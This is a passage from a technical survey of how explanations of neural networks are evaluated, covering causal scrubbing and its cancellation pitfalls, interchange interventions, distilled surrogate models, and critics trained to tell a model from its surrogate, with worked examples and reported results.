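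Causal scrubbing replaces a component's activation with one from another input, instead of setting it to zero, because the hypothesis claims only that the component carries no relevant information. Deleting the component tests a different claim and can give the wrong answer. The causal scrubbing paper gives the example of a network that normally relies on a module M2 but has learned to fall back on M3 when M2 outputs zero. Setting M2 to zero would activate the backup, and M2 would look irrelevant. An activation from another input would give the network the wrong information, and the loss would rise.

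### From scrubbed loss to a percentage

Chan and colleagues convert the scrubbed loss into a percentage with the same formula as for dictionaries, but their baseline is the unchanged network's loss after the correct labels are randomly shuffled, rather than the loss with activations set to zero.

Their main example is a small three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. They believed that two attention heads check whether the numbers of opening and closing parentheses are equal, and that a third checks the nesting. The nesting is correct if opening parentheses never outnumber closing ones when the string is read from the right. To test this explanation, they drew one input for each of the three heads on each run, and a random input for the rest of the network. Each head's input had to give the same result as the reference input on that head's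 test.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unchanged network) | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Two heads compare the counts, one checks the nesting | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The first two heads also check that the string starts with "(" | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| As above, with details of how earlier layers feed the heads | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| None (shuffled labels) | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

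Chan and colleagues used the scores to improve the explanation. Adding the check on the first parenthesis roughly halved the loss on balanced strings, and the drop to 72% showed that their account of the earlier layers was still incomplete.

As with dictionaries, a poor baseline makes the percentages look better than the losses. An accuracy of 61% with shuffled labels implies that about 27% of the strings are balanced. If the loss is in nats, a model that ignored the string and always gave a 27% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of about 0.58. The most detailed hypothesis has twice that loss and still recovers 72%, because shuffling the labels of a very confident network produces a very large loss. Chan and colleagues know that their baseline is worse than an uninformed guess, but they chose it because they want to explain the guesses the network actually makes. They warn that the percentage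 means little as a fraction.

The accuracies are easier to interpret. The unchanged network is almost never wrong, so when the scrubbed network makes an error, the two nearly always disagree. The best critic that sees the string and the predicted label would therefore have an advantage of about 0.12 against the first hypothesis, 0.09 against the second and 0.18 against the third. Chan and colleagues did not train a critic, but for a network this accurate, a critic would detect little beyond what the drop in accuracy already shows.

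When the network makes mistakes, scrubbing can correct some and introduce others, leaving the average unchanged, as with the two image classifiers that were equally accurate but wrong on different images. For a two-class network with an error rate of 1%, this could hide disagreements on at most 2% of inputs. Language models leave much more room for errors to cancel, because nobody can predict the next word with certainty and so their loss is always well above zero.

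### Two examples of cancellation

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest demonstrations, testing the method on small programs whose workings were known. In the first example, the input is two bits and the correct label is their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if the bits differ. The model returns the first bit instead. The hypothesis is that only the second bit matters, which is completely wrong. Scrubbing therefore keeps the second bit and replaces the first with a random one, so the output is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

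| Input | Label | Model's output | Model's loss | Average loss after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Both averages are 0.5, which Scheurer and colleagues count as 100% of the loss recovered. The loss with shuffled labels is also 0.5, so the formula strictly gives 0/0, but a researcher who compared the two averages would find no difference.

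The post reports no critic, but the best critic's accuracy is easy to calculate. Suppose a critic sees the reference input and one output, and guesses "model" if the output equals the first bit. It is right about all of the model's outputs and half of the scrubbed ones, so its accuracy is 75% and its advantage is 0.5. No critic can do better, because half of the scrubbed outputs are identical to the model's.

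A critic that sees only the output and the label can do no better than 50%, because the four combinations of output and label occur equally often both in the model and after scrubbing. For the same reason, no metric computed from outputs and labels alone can detect the error, whether it is accuracy, squared error or the full distribution of losses. The critic succeeds because it also sees the input. This example supports Chan and colleagues' doubt that comparing distributions of performance instead of averages would fix the method's problems.

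In the second example the model does much better than chance. The input is a list of digits followed by a last element that is either −1 or 1, and the label is the sum of the whole list. The model computes the sum and adds 2 by mistake, so its absolute error is always 2. The hypothesis says that the last element is irrelevant. Scrubbing replaces this element at random, with these results:

- half the time the new element equals the old one, and the error stays at 2;
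- a quarter of the time −1 replaces 1, and the error falls to 0;
- a quarter of the time 1 replaces −1, and the error rises to 4.

The mean error is still 2.0. With shuffled labels it is 6.0, so the formula gives 100%. A critic that sees the list and the output can check whether the output is the sum plus 2. This is always true of the model but true of only half the scrubbed outputs, so the critic's accuracy is again 75%. Here the critic could also use the label instead of the list, since an error of 0 or 4 can only come from the scrubbed version. Averaging the squared error would also have revealed the mistake, because that average rises from 4 to 6.

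The hypothesis that Chan and colleagues use as their upper baseline recovers 100% of the loss for any classifier, however inaccurate. Under this hypothesis, the network's output encodes the correct label, so scrubbing may replace its output on one balanced string with its output on any other balanced string. This moves the network's mistakes to different inputs but preserves how often each output occurs with each label. For a classifier that is wrong on 10% of each class, the best critic that sees the input would have an advantage of 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18.

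Scrubbing can even improve a model's score. In another example from Chan and colleagues, the model must guess the last bit of a number's hash, which it cannot compute. In easy mode a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the model guesses. In hard mode a right answer earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20, so the model answers "I don't know" and scores 0. Its average score over both modes is 0.25. A false hypothesis says that the model outputs its guess in easy mode and the correct answer in hard mode. Scrubbing then replaces half of the hard inputs with easy ones on which the model happens to guess the right bit. The average score rises to 2.625, more than ten times what the model can earn. A critic that sees the mode and the answer would detect guesses in hard mode and refusals in easy mode, and would be right 75% of the time.

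With such an improvement, a hypothesis can omit something useful without lowering its score. Suppose one mechanism adds 10 to the model's score for a token, a second subtracts 3 and a third adds 3. A hypothesis that mentions only the first mechanism predicts the total perfectly. Chan and colleagues expect such exact cancellation to be rare, particularly on the data the model was trained on, since training should remove components that only do harm.

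### Should an explanation account for noise?

Chan and colleagues considered comparing the full behaviour rather than an average, but preferred the expected loss. Some of a model's behaviour may be noise, and an explanation would have to account for that noise to match the full distribution. Even a network with random weights, which does nothing interesting, would need a detailed explanation. They add that matching the behaviour would not prove the explanation's claims about the internals.

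They have a concrete kind of noise in mind. In one of their toy models, a single neuron has to represent two independent features, x₁ and x₂, and its output is

$$(cx_1 + dx_2)^2 + e = c^2x_1^2 + d^2x_2^2 + 2cd\,x_1x_2 + e.$$

The task needs only the two squares. The product term is interference that remains because the model has too few neurons. A sensible hypothesis explains the squares and treats the product as random error, so scrubbing replaces the product with its value from another example. The average loss stays about the same, but almost every individual output changes. A critic given exact inputs and outputs could reach an advantage near 1 against this good explanation, so the objection is serious for such critics. Rounding the outputs would help only if the interference is small.

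The drawback of the expected loss is that it can hide errors that matter on other datasets, as the XOR example shows. A defender of the method argued in the comments on the post that researchers often want to know why a model does well on one dataset so that they can predict how it will do on another. Suppose the new dataset contains only inputs whose second bit is 0. The model is then always right, because the first bit equals the label, but the hypothesis that only the second bit matters implies an accuracy of 50%. The expected loss on the original dataset did not reveal this difference, so it failed at the purpose for which its defenders chose it. Another commenter noted that a heuristic with no net effect on one dataset may be crucial on another.

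A researcher could keep both the critic and the allowance for noise by making two comparisons. They would first have to specify which part of the computation the hypothesis treats as noise. One critic would compare the original model with a version in which only that part is swapped at random, and its advantage would measure how much behaviour the explanation treats as noise. A second critic would compare that version with the fully scrubbed model to find errors in the rest of the explanation. In the neuron example, the first critic's advantage would be large and the second's near zero. In the XOR example, a researcher who called the first bit noise would have to report an advantage of 0.5 for that bit.

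Comparing losses example by example is a compromise that takes less work. Causal scrubbing averages the losses before comparing them. One commenter suggested instead taking the absolute change in loss on each example and then averaging the changes. This gives 0.5 for the XOR model and 1.0 for the sum, whereas the original method gives zero for both. Scheurer and colleagues also recommend looking at individual examples, and report that researchers at Redwood had begun to do so.

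This needs no training and would catch most of the errors described above, so it should probably be the default. It still misses changes that don't affect an example's loss. Suppose a language model assigns 20% probability to the correct next word and 80% to one wrong word. If scrubbing moves the 80% to a different wrong word, the loss stays the same, but the best critic's advantage for that input is 0.8.

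### Different mechanisms with the same behaviour

Two functions are extensionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input, even if they compute it differently. Scheurer and colleagues built a program that takes two numbers from 1 to 9, x₀ and x₁, and checks whether 1/x₀ is less than 1/x₁. They tested the hypothesis that it checks whether x₀ is greater than x₁. The two conditions are equivalent for positive numbers, so the scrubbed loss was 0, although the program never compares x₀ with x₁ directly.

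A critic that sees only inputs and outputs would also have an advantage of zero. The two conditions can differ when one number is negative. For example, 2 is greater than −1, but its reciprocal, 1/2, is not less than the reciprocal of −1, which is −1. Neither causal scrubbing nor a critic would detect this difference from positive numbers alone. An explanation that passes on one dataset is compatible with every mechanism that behaves the same way on that dataset, including mechanisms that behave badly on other data.

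Causal scrubbing can distinguish mechanisms if the hypothesis is specific enough. A hypothesis with a single node labelled "sorts the list" passes for any sorting procedure. If the researcher instead maps the steps of quicksort onto parts of a network that uses mergesort, the swaps will disrupt the computation and the loss will rise. Scheurer and colleagues showed this with a program that adds four digits from left to right. They tested 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order of addition. Exchanging the first two digits correctly made no difference. The other changes of order raised the scrubbed loss, and more serious mistakes raised it further.

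All 24 orders produce the same sum, so if each hypothesis were a separate program, a critic comparing its outputs with the original's would have zero advantage against any of them. The same critic could reject the wrong orders by comparing the original program with its scrubbed version, because swaps based on a false claim about the internals change the output. Causal scrubbing and critics therefore work well together, with the hypothesis determining the swaps and the critic looking for changes that the average loss would hide. Even together, they would accept the vague hypothesis that the program "adds the digits".

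Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of LIME in *Causal Abstraction*. LIME is a popular method that fits a simple model to a network's behaviour near one input. It gives the same explanation for any two networks that behave identically.

### Letting an adversary choose the swaps

Causal scrubbing makes as many swaps as the hypothesis permits. Buck Shlegeris, one of its developers, wrote in the comments on the post that the result is best seen as one aggressive prediction of the hypothesis. A false hypothesis can lead to a true prediction, so passing the test does not prove much. Shlegeris proposed an alternative in which an adversary chooses the permitted swaps that make the hypothesis look worst. If the hypothesis is true, no choice of swaps should make a difference.

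Chan and colleagues had already described a version of this, which they call "join". The adversary proposes a second hypothesis, and the test allows only swaps that both hypotheses permit. The adversary can then add details that the original hypothesis left out and see whether the score changes.

This defeats the XOR hypothesis. When the second bit is 0, the model is always right, so swapping the first bit can only hurt. When it is 1, the model is always wrong, so swapping can only help. An adversary that blocks the helpful swaps raises the average loss from 0.5 to 0.75, and one that blocks the harmful swaps lowers it to 0.25.

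The same adversary cannot expose the second example. Even after a join, scrubbing draws replacements at random from a group of inputs, so −1 and 1 remain equally common and the increases and decreases in the last element balance. The error never goes below zero, so its mean stays at 2.0 whatever the adversary blocks. One commenter described a stronger adversary, which picks a particular replacement instead of a random one. If it always sets the last element to 1, the error is 2 for half the lists and 4 for the others, so the mean rises to 3.0.

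A critic that sees inputs and outputs detects both errors without searching over swaps, but the adversary can find a harmful combination of swaps that random sampling would almost never produce. However, one commenter pointed out that the worst case varies less smoothly than an average and is less informative about how wrong a hypothesis is.

The adversary may want to describe the network with a graph of a different shape, for instance by splitting one node into two, but Chan and colleagues do not know how to join two hypotheses whose graphs cannot be combined. Rewriting the graph can also make a hypothesis look more accurate than it is. In the neuron example, a researcher could write the interference as two equal halves and let scrubbing draw each half from a different input. The halves would then partly cancel, and the variance of the interference would fall by half. Chan and colleagues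 suspect that no efficient procedure can reject every false explanation, so they look to an adversary rather than something like a proof checker.

### Intervening on the explanation as well

Causal scrubbing uses the interpretation graph to determine which inputs count as equivalent. Geiger and colleagues point out that it never changes a value inside the interpretation to see what the interpretation then predicts. In their theory of causal abstraction, by contrast, a researcher makes matching changes to the network and to a proposed algorithm, and checks that the results agree.

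*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), illustrates this with addition. The proposed algorithm for 17 + 25 adds the units, carries a 1 and reaches 42. If the researcher replaces that 1 with the carry from another sum, 30 + 47, which is 0, the algorithm returns 32. The researcher then transplants the activations that supposedly hold the carry from the network's run on 30 + 47 into its run on 17 + 25. If the network also answers 32, that is evidence that those activations do hold the carry.

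Geiger and colleagues define the general score as

$$\mathbb{S}_{i\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{Sim}\big(\tau(M_i),\; M^*_{\omega(i)}\big)\Big].$$

Here M_i is the network's state after an intervention i, and τ translates it into the variables of the algorithm M*. The algorithm undergoes the corresponding intervention ω(i). Sim compares the two results, P gives the frequency of each intervention, and S summarises the comparisons, usually with an average, or with a maximum if the worst case matters.

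Sim compares individual results before S averages them, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel if Sim counts mismatches. The XOR hypothesis fails because an algorithm that returns the second bit agrees with a model that returns the first bit on only half the inputs.

If Sim checks whether the two outputs match, the average is the interchange-intervention accuracy mentioned earlier. For deterministic systems, one minus this accuracy is the best critic's advantage, so the scores in MIB can be read as critic scores. For the carry in Llama-3.1 8B, an open language model, the best method reached 66% accuracy, so the best critic's advantage on those tests would be 0.34. Mueller and colleagues see only faint signs of a carry in this model. Results for Gemma-2 2B were no better than chance, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not use such a variable at all.

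Sparse autoencoders do poorly on the same tests. Mueller and colleagues tried to find where Llama stores the position of the correct answer to easy science questions with four options. Selecting individual neurons averaged 69% accuracy across layers, while selecting entries from a sparse autoencoder averaged 55%. The best method learned directions in the activations specifically for this variable and averaged 74%.

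MIB also evaluates circuits, using a score that resembles loss recovered:

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}{m(\text{full network}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}.$$

The quantity m measures how strongly the model favours one answer over another. Activations outside the circuit come from a paired input that usually has a different answer. Mueller and colleagues calculate f for circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of the network's connections. They report the area under the curve, which is larger when circuits perform well. They also report the area between the curve and 1, which is smaller when circuits behave like the full network. A circuit that omits a harmful component can have f above 1, which improves the first measure and worsens the second.

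The second measure would also help with the cancelling mechanisms described earlier, which contributed 10, −3 and 3. A circuit with only the first has f = 1 and looks perfect. Adding one of the others changes f to 0.7 or 1.3, which reveals the gap. However, if m is an average over the dataset, effects on different examples can still cancel.

In the tests that locate variables such as the carry, Mueller and colleagues exclude every example in which the model answers the original or the paired input incorrectly. This makes it clearer what a successful intervention should do, but the scores then don't cover the model's mistakes. Gemma-2 2B answers about 79% of the easy science questions correctly, so the evaluation excludes at least a fifth of its behaviour on them. Mueller and colleagues mention explaining failures as a possible extension.

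## Distilled surrogates and critics used in their training

Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions test an explanation by running the network with some of its activations swapped. A distilled student runs separately from the target model, or teacher, so a researcher can compare the two models' answers without access to the teacher's internals. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020), an introductory guide, points out that the student also takes the same inputs as the teacher, so a reader can see how each input affects the prediction.

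### Common students and their scores

The student is usually a decision tree, a linear model or an additive model. A tree applies a series of tests to the input and gives a prediction at the end of each path. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. An additive model replaces each weight with a curve, so predicted risk, for example, can fall with age up to 60 and then rise.

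To train any of these, the researcher runs inputs through the teacher and fits the student to the teacher's outputs instead of the true labels. For classifiers that output probabilities, the standard loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{KD} = -\tau^2 \sum_j \sigma_j\!\left(\frac{z_t}{\tau}\right)\log \sigma_j\!\left(\frac{z_s}{\tau}\right),$$

where z_t and z_s are the raw class scores of teacher and student, and σ turns scores into probabilities. A higher temperature τ makes the probabilities more even, so the student also has to learn how the teacher ranks unlikely classes.

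*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) measures a student classifier's fidelity to its teacher by the share of inputs on which both models have the same top class, and by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the teacher's probabilities to the student's. If the teacher predicts a number, the usual score is R², the share of the variance in the teacher's predictions that the student explains. A student that always returns the teacher's average prediction has an R² of 0.

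Agreement can be misleading when one class is rare. If a fraud detector flags 1% of payments, a student that never flags a payment agrees with it 99% of the time. The best critic's advantage is then only 0.01, which is no more informative than the agreement rate. Some work that *Unifying VXAI* reviews therefore calculates fidelity separately for each class, and a critic could be tested the same way.

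Agreement also rises when two models are both good at the task. In an example from Stanton and colleagues, three independently trained models have accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest can agree with the best on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one must agree with it on at least 70%. Stanton and colleagues therefore train a control student in the same way from a different teacher. If the control agrees with the original teacher as often as the real student does, the agreement comes from general competence. A critic's score needs the same control, because a surrogate that does no better than the control explains the task rather than this network.

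Students often match their teachers poorly even when a perfect match is possible. Stanton and colleagues trained students with the same architecture as the teacher, so a student could in principle have copied the teacher's weights. On handwritten digits, a small network agreed with its teacher over 99% of the time once it had enough examples. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, a larger network fell far short of that, even with extra generated images. Stanton and colleagues identify the difficulty of the optimisation as a key cause. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that agreement always stayed below 100%.

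A low fidelity score may come from poor training rather than from the limits of the surrogate's model class. Linear surrogates largely avoid this problem because least squares finds the best linear fit exactly.

### A close match that predicts worse

In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) tested whether a linear student that closely matches a neural network also captures what makes the network accurate. For each dataset, Eshbaugh trained a network and a linear baseline on the data, and a linear student on the network's predictions. The table gives R² for each comparison.

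| Task | Student vs network | Network vs truth | Student vs truth | Baseline vs truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic curve, x·sin(x) plus noise | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The synthetic task was a sanity check, since no straight line fits the curve. On medical costs, the student matched the network closely (0.9186 before rounding), but it predicted real costs less accurately than both the network and the baseline, which is as simple as the student.

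Even with an R² of 0.92, the student typically departs from the network by √(1 − 0.9186), or about 0.29 standard deviations of the network's predictions. The missing 8% of the variance is about as large as the network's lead of 0.09 over the baseline, so it could contain most of what makes the network better than a linear model. If the student's departures were unrelated to the network's own errors, the student would score about 0.80 on real costs. It actually scored 0.67, which means that its departures tended to add to the network's errors.

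In Eshbaugh's third dataset, on Californian house prices, the student had about the same fidelity to the network in two income ranges, but predicted real prices less accurately than the network in one and more accurately in the other. The network learned only from districts in the middle 80% of incomes. In new districts from that range, the student's R² with the network was about 0.65, and its typical error on real prices was 0.20 larger than the network's 0.52. In the richest tenth, R² was again about 0.65, but the student's error was 0.09 smaller than the network's 0.93. In the poorest tenth, R² fell to 0.29.

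This doesn't make the students bad explanations of the networks, but neither fidelity nor a critic's score is a guide to their accuracy on the real task. A readable model trained directly on the data is a useful extra comparison, which some authors cited in *Unifying VXAI* recommend. If that model performs as well as the network, using it may be better than explaining the network.

### Finding a missing input from shared errors

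A student can also fail because the researcher lacks some of the teacher's inputs. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, developed a test for this while auditing COMPAS, a proprietary score from 1 to 10 for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They could not query COMPAS and had only records that the news organisation ProPublica had obtained from a Florida county and that listed each person's score, some features, and whether the person reoffended.

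Tan and colleagues trained two additive models on the same records, a mimic model that predicts the COMPAS score and an outcome model that predicts reoffending. Because each model is a sum of curves, they could subtract one model's curve for a feature from the other's. The curves for the number of prior offences nearly matched. For defendants aged 18 and 19, the mimic model predicted low risk, but the outcome model did not. The mimic model also rated African American defendants as riskier, and white defendants as less risky, than the outcomes warranted. Tan and colleagues add that the outcomes may themselves reflect past discrimination.

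These comparisons are only as reliable as the mimic model, which had a typical error of about 2 points on the ten-point scale. Tan and colleagues therefore tested whether the records lacked something COMPAS uses. For example, COMPAS might use employment data that helps predict reoffending but is missing from the records. Both models would then make larger errors on people whose employment is unusual given their other features, so the two models' errors would be correlated.

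The 95% confidence interval for the correlation was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS. The correlations for the three other audited scoring systems were zero or very close to it. Other results also suggested that COMPAS used a missing input. A random forest, a much more flexible model, mimicked COMPAS no better than the additive model did, and adding 3,000 people reduced the typical error only from 2.0 to 1.98.

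The test has two weaknesses. It cannot find a missing feature that affects the score but does not help predict reoffending. Errors could also be correlated because both additive models are too simple in the same way, although the random forest's failure makes that less likely here.

A critic could fail to detect that a student lacks an input. Suppose COMPAS gives half of a group of defendants with identical records a score of 3 and the other half a 7, because of a feature the records omit. A student that assigned 3 or 7 at random would produce the right distribution, and a critic given only the records and the score would have an advantage of zero. A critic also given data on who reoffended could succeed, because the people COMPAS scores at 7 would reoffend more often than those the student randomly scores at 7. Giving a critic the real outcomes would therefore apply the idea behind the test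 by Tan and colleagues.

### The same answers for different reasons

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, study a different kind of surrogate: an open language model that stands in for a closed one. Nobody trained it to imitate the closed model, and it is no easier to read, but researchers can inspect its internals. The question is whether what they find there also holds for the closed model. Chlenski and colleagues propose a ladder of tests:

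- Prediction fidelity compares the two models' log-odds, which measure how strongly each model prefers one answer to another.
- Attribution fidelity compares how much the log-odds change when the researcher removes one sentence from the prompt.
- Mechanistic fidelity compares internal quantities, such as how much attention each sentence receives.
- Cross-level fidelity measures how well the surrogate's internals predict the target model's attributions.

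The researchers tested eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The table shows the median squared correlation, r², between pairs of models on BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions about short passages. The comparisons of internals cover only the five models whose internals the researchers could access.

| What is compared | Median r² |
|---|---|
| Log-odds of the answer | 0.72 |
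| Effect of removing a sentence | 0.45 |
| Average attention to a sentence | 0.90 |
| Size of the internal change after removing a sentence | 0.84 |
| How far that change points towards one of the answers | 0.20 |
| Surrogate's average attention against the target's attributions | 0.002 |

Models that gave similar answers often relied on different sentences. Attention patterns were very similar across models but barely predicted which sentences mattered. The median for attributions was 0.45, well above the 0.175 that Chlenski and colleagues got by shuffling them and well below the ceiling of at least 0.913 that they estimated from repeated runs.

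Part of the gap between predictions and attributions comes from models answering correctly, the problem that Stanton and colleagues address with a control student. The medians were 0.50 for predictions and 0.43 for attributions among questions whose correct answer is "true", and 0.41 and 0.43 among "false" questions. When Chlenski and colleagues kept only questions that both models answered correctly, attributions agreed much better than predictions, although this selection also narrows the range of log-odds. The ladder's order of difficulty can therefore change with the choice of questions.

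Averages also hide differences between prompts. Qwen 2.5-14B was the best open surrogate for GPT-4o. On the one-third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, it identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for a count of shared words. On the remaining prompts, it succeeded 47% of the time. Researchers can use the strength of that support to decide where to trust the surrogate, because measuring it requires only the surrogate's own attributions.

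Squared correlation is unaffected by differences in scale that a critic would detect. Suppose the target's log-odds are always 2 or −2 and the surrogate's are always a tenth of that. Then r² is 1, and both models always assign the higher probability to the same answer. But the target gives that answer with probability 0.88 and the surrogate with probability 0.55. A critic shown each question with one sampled answer could reach an advantage of 0.33.

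### Training a student against a critic

The students described so far either learned from a fixed loss or were not trained to imitate. A critic can instead provide the training signal, as in Generative Adversarial Distillation, which Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) present in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. The student is an ordinary language model that is meant to take less compute to run than its teacher and does not provide an explanation of it. The method is relevant here because it shows what happens when a student learns from a critic.

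1. The researchers collect the teacher's answers to a large set of prompts.
2. They train the student to reproduce these answers for one pass through the data.
3. They build a discriminator from a copy of the student's weights, with an added output that gives each answer a single score. It practises on the same data during the student's first pass.
4. For each prompt, the student writes eight answers of its own, and the discriminator scores them.
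5. Reinforcement learning makes the student more likely to write answers that score above the average of their group.
6. The discriminator trains on pairs of answers, one from the teacher and one from the student, and learns to score the teacher's higher. Steps 4 to 6 then repeat.

The discriminator's loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons:

$$-\log \sigma\big(D(y_t) - D(y_s)\big),$$

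where D is the discriminator's score, y_t is the teacher's answer, y_s is the student's, and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability. A discriminator that cannot tell the answers apart has a loss of log 2. Comparing pairs is easier than judging single answers, so the results need converting. If the best possible discriminator picked the teacher's answer in 60% of pairs, the best critic's advantage on single answers would lie between 0.11 and 0.20.

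Step 4 makes the training "on-policy", meaning the student gets feedback on its own writing. In sequence-level distillation, the standard alternative, the student only learns to continue the teacher's text, so it never practises recovering from its own mistakes.

Chi and colleagues used GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. GPT-4o rated the answers to 500 held-out prompts against reference answers it had written. The teacher scored 51.7.

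| Student | Before distillation | Sequence-level distillation | Adversarial distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

Human raters also preferred the adversarial students in most comparisons. These results measure quality, and a student can improve without becoming more like its teacher. The 14B student's answers averaged 439 tokens after adversarial training, compared with 329 for the teacher and 319 after sequence-level distillation. A critic that only counted tokens might therefore distinguish the adversarial student from the teacher more easily. The adversarial student's answers also shared fewer short word sequences with the teacher's.

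Adversarial training may help a chatbot, but it could make an explanation leave out whole types of behaviour, which is a more serious problem. In a small experiment by Chi and colleagues, the teacher was a distribution over ten outcomes with several peaks, and the student could represent only one peak. Sequence-level distillation spread the student's probability over all the peaks, while adversarial training concentrated it where the student could match the teacher well.

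### Why the training critic is a poor judge

A student trained against a critic changes only in response to differences the critic detects. Training removes those differences first, so the critic misses most of the ones that remain. A score of 50% for the training critic is therefore a poor measure of how much remains.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, measured this effect. They trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets while preventing an adversary from detecting, from the network's internal representation, whether the author wrote in African American or standard American English. The adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, no better than guessing. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary on the same tweets. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in training.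 In the other combinations of task and author trait, new classifiers reached between 57.3% and 63.1%.

The adversary's advantage was about zero, while the new classifiers' ranged from 0.12 to 0.26. These classifiers identified a trait of the author rather than the source of an answer, but the adversarial training works the same way. Capacity cannot explain the gap, since the new classifier had the same architecture as the adversary. A more likely reason is that the adversary had to adapt to a network that changed at every step. Larger adversaries and groups of adversaries reduced the leak, but no method removed it completely.

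The failure is more obvious when the critic stops learning. Chi and colleagues trained one student against a frozen discriminator. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that looked nothing like the teacher's. The discriminator's training had included no such answers, so it had not learned to reject them. When the discriminator kept learning, the problem did not appear over thousands of steps.

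The best critic for training may also be weaker than the best critic for measurement. A 3B student scored 48.9 when trained with a 3B discriminator and 47.8 with a 7B one. Chi and colleagues recommend keeping the student and discriminator balanced, because a discriminator that succeeds too easily gives the student little useful feedback. A researcher measuring what the student leaves out has no reason to limit the critic's strength.

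The critic's accuracy during training is also a poor guide to progress. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *TAD*, used a discriminator to train a robot-control model from recordings of a better one. In an early run, the discriminator was right 99.8% of the time and the robot did not improve. When they weakened the discriminator to between 70% and 80% accuracy, the robot still did not improve. Later runs, with a higher learning rate for the robot's model among other changes, raised the robot's success at placing objects from 26.2% to 76.6%. In these runs the discriminator received only the robot's joint positions, so it could not have detected a robot that made the right movements but missed the object.

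Fixed scores have a similar weakness. *Unifying VXAI* warns that a metric may become unreliable once researchers optimise for it. A tree fitted by squared error will tend to look better on R² than on measures it was not trained on. Held-out data shows whether the tree has memorised its training examples, but not whether the measure leaves something out.

### Fresh critics

The remedy is to freeze the surrogate and train new critics from scratch. Im, Ma and colleagues (2018) did this for image generators in *Quantitatively Evaluating GANs With Divergences Proposed for Training*. They scored three types of generator, each trained with a different discriminator loss, using new critics trained on several losses. The new critics did not favour generators that had been trained with the same loss as the critic. On handwritten digits, for example, a generator trained with a least-squares loss scored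 best even when the critic used the Wasserstein loss, with which one of the other generators had been trained. The results were similar for critics of four sizes.

*Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization* (2020) reports that a neural critic scored an adversarially trained generator above two models trained by maximum likelihood. The paper suggests that the generator may have scored higher because its training objective resembled the critic's. This is compatible with what Im and colleagues found, since they mainly compared adversarial generators with each other. The risk of bias is probably greatest when a researcher compares an adversarially trained surrogate with one fitted by an ordinary loss.

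Several different critics would reduce that risk. For a surrogate that writes text, one could be a simple classifier that uses only word counts and length, another a pretrained language model, and a third a new copy of the training critic. If the copy succeeds where the original failed, the original was badly trained. If only the other critics succeed, the training critic's design probably had a blind spot. All of them need new inputs and new answers from both systems. The researcher should pick the best critic on one held-out set and report its advantage on another, to avoid reporting a lucky score. If the researcher then changes the surrogate in response to these results, the final test needs new critics and new data.

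### Several scores for one student

An invented example shows how these scores can differ. A shop's chatbot answers refund requests by sampling "yes" or "no" from its probabilities. The student is a decision tree that splits customers only by whether their return is late. It gives each group the chatbot's average probability of "yes" for that group.

| Request | Share of requests | Chatbot says yes | Tree says yes |
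|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 60% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Late | 30% | 0.20 | 0.325 |
| Late, but the item is faulty | 10% | 0.70 | 0.325 |

The tree omits the exception for faulty items, and the scores make this look more or less serious:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Same most likely answer | 90% |
| Same sampled answer | 72% |
| R² between the probabilities | 0.81 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.041 nats |
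| Best advantage if the critic sees only lateness and the answer | 0 |
| Best advantage if the critic also sees whether the item is faulty | 0.075 |

The 72% agreement is close to the chatbot's agreement with itself, since two of its own sampled answers match only 75% of the time. The critic that cannot see faults has no advantage in telling the chatbot and the tree apart, because each says yes to 32.5% of late requests. Training the tree against this critic would have given no reason to change the tree further.

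A fresh critic with access to the faults can reach 0.075, which would be easy to detect with 10,000 held-out answers. Its most confident verdicts would be about late requests for faulty items. If the researcher then added a question about faults, the tree would match the chatbot exactly.

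## Critics that search for the inputs where an explanation fails

Even a fresh critic can only detect differences on the inputs it receives. In most of the tests so far, the critic was passive and judged answers to inputs that the researcher drew at random from a fixed distribution. A searching critic chooses the inputs, or the changes to a network's activations, to find where the target model and the surrogate differ most.

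Let d(x) be the total variation distance between the two systems' answers to a single input x. The best passive critic's advantage is the average of d(x) over the distribution μ, while a searching critic looks for the maximum over a set X of permitted inputs:
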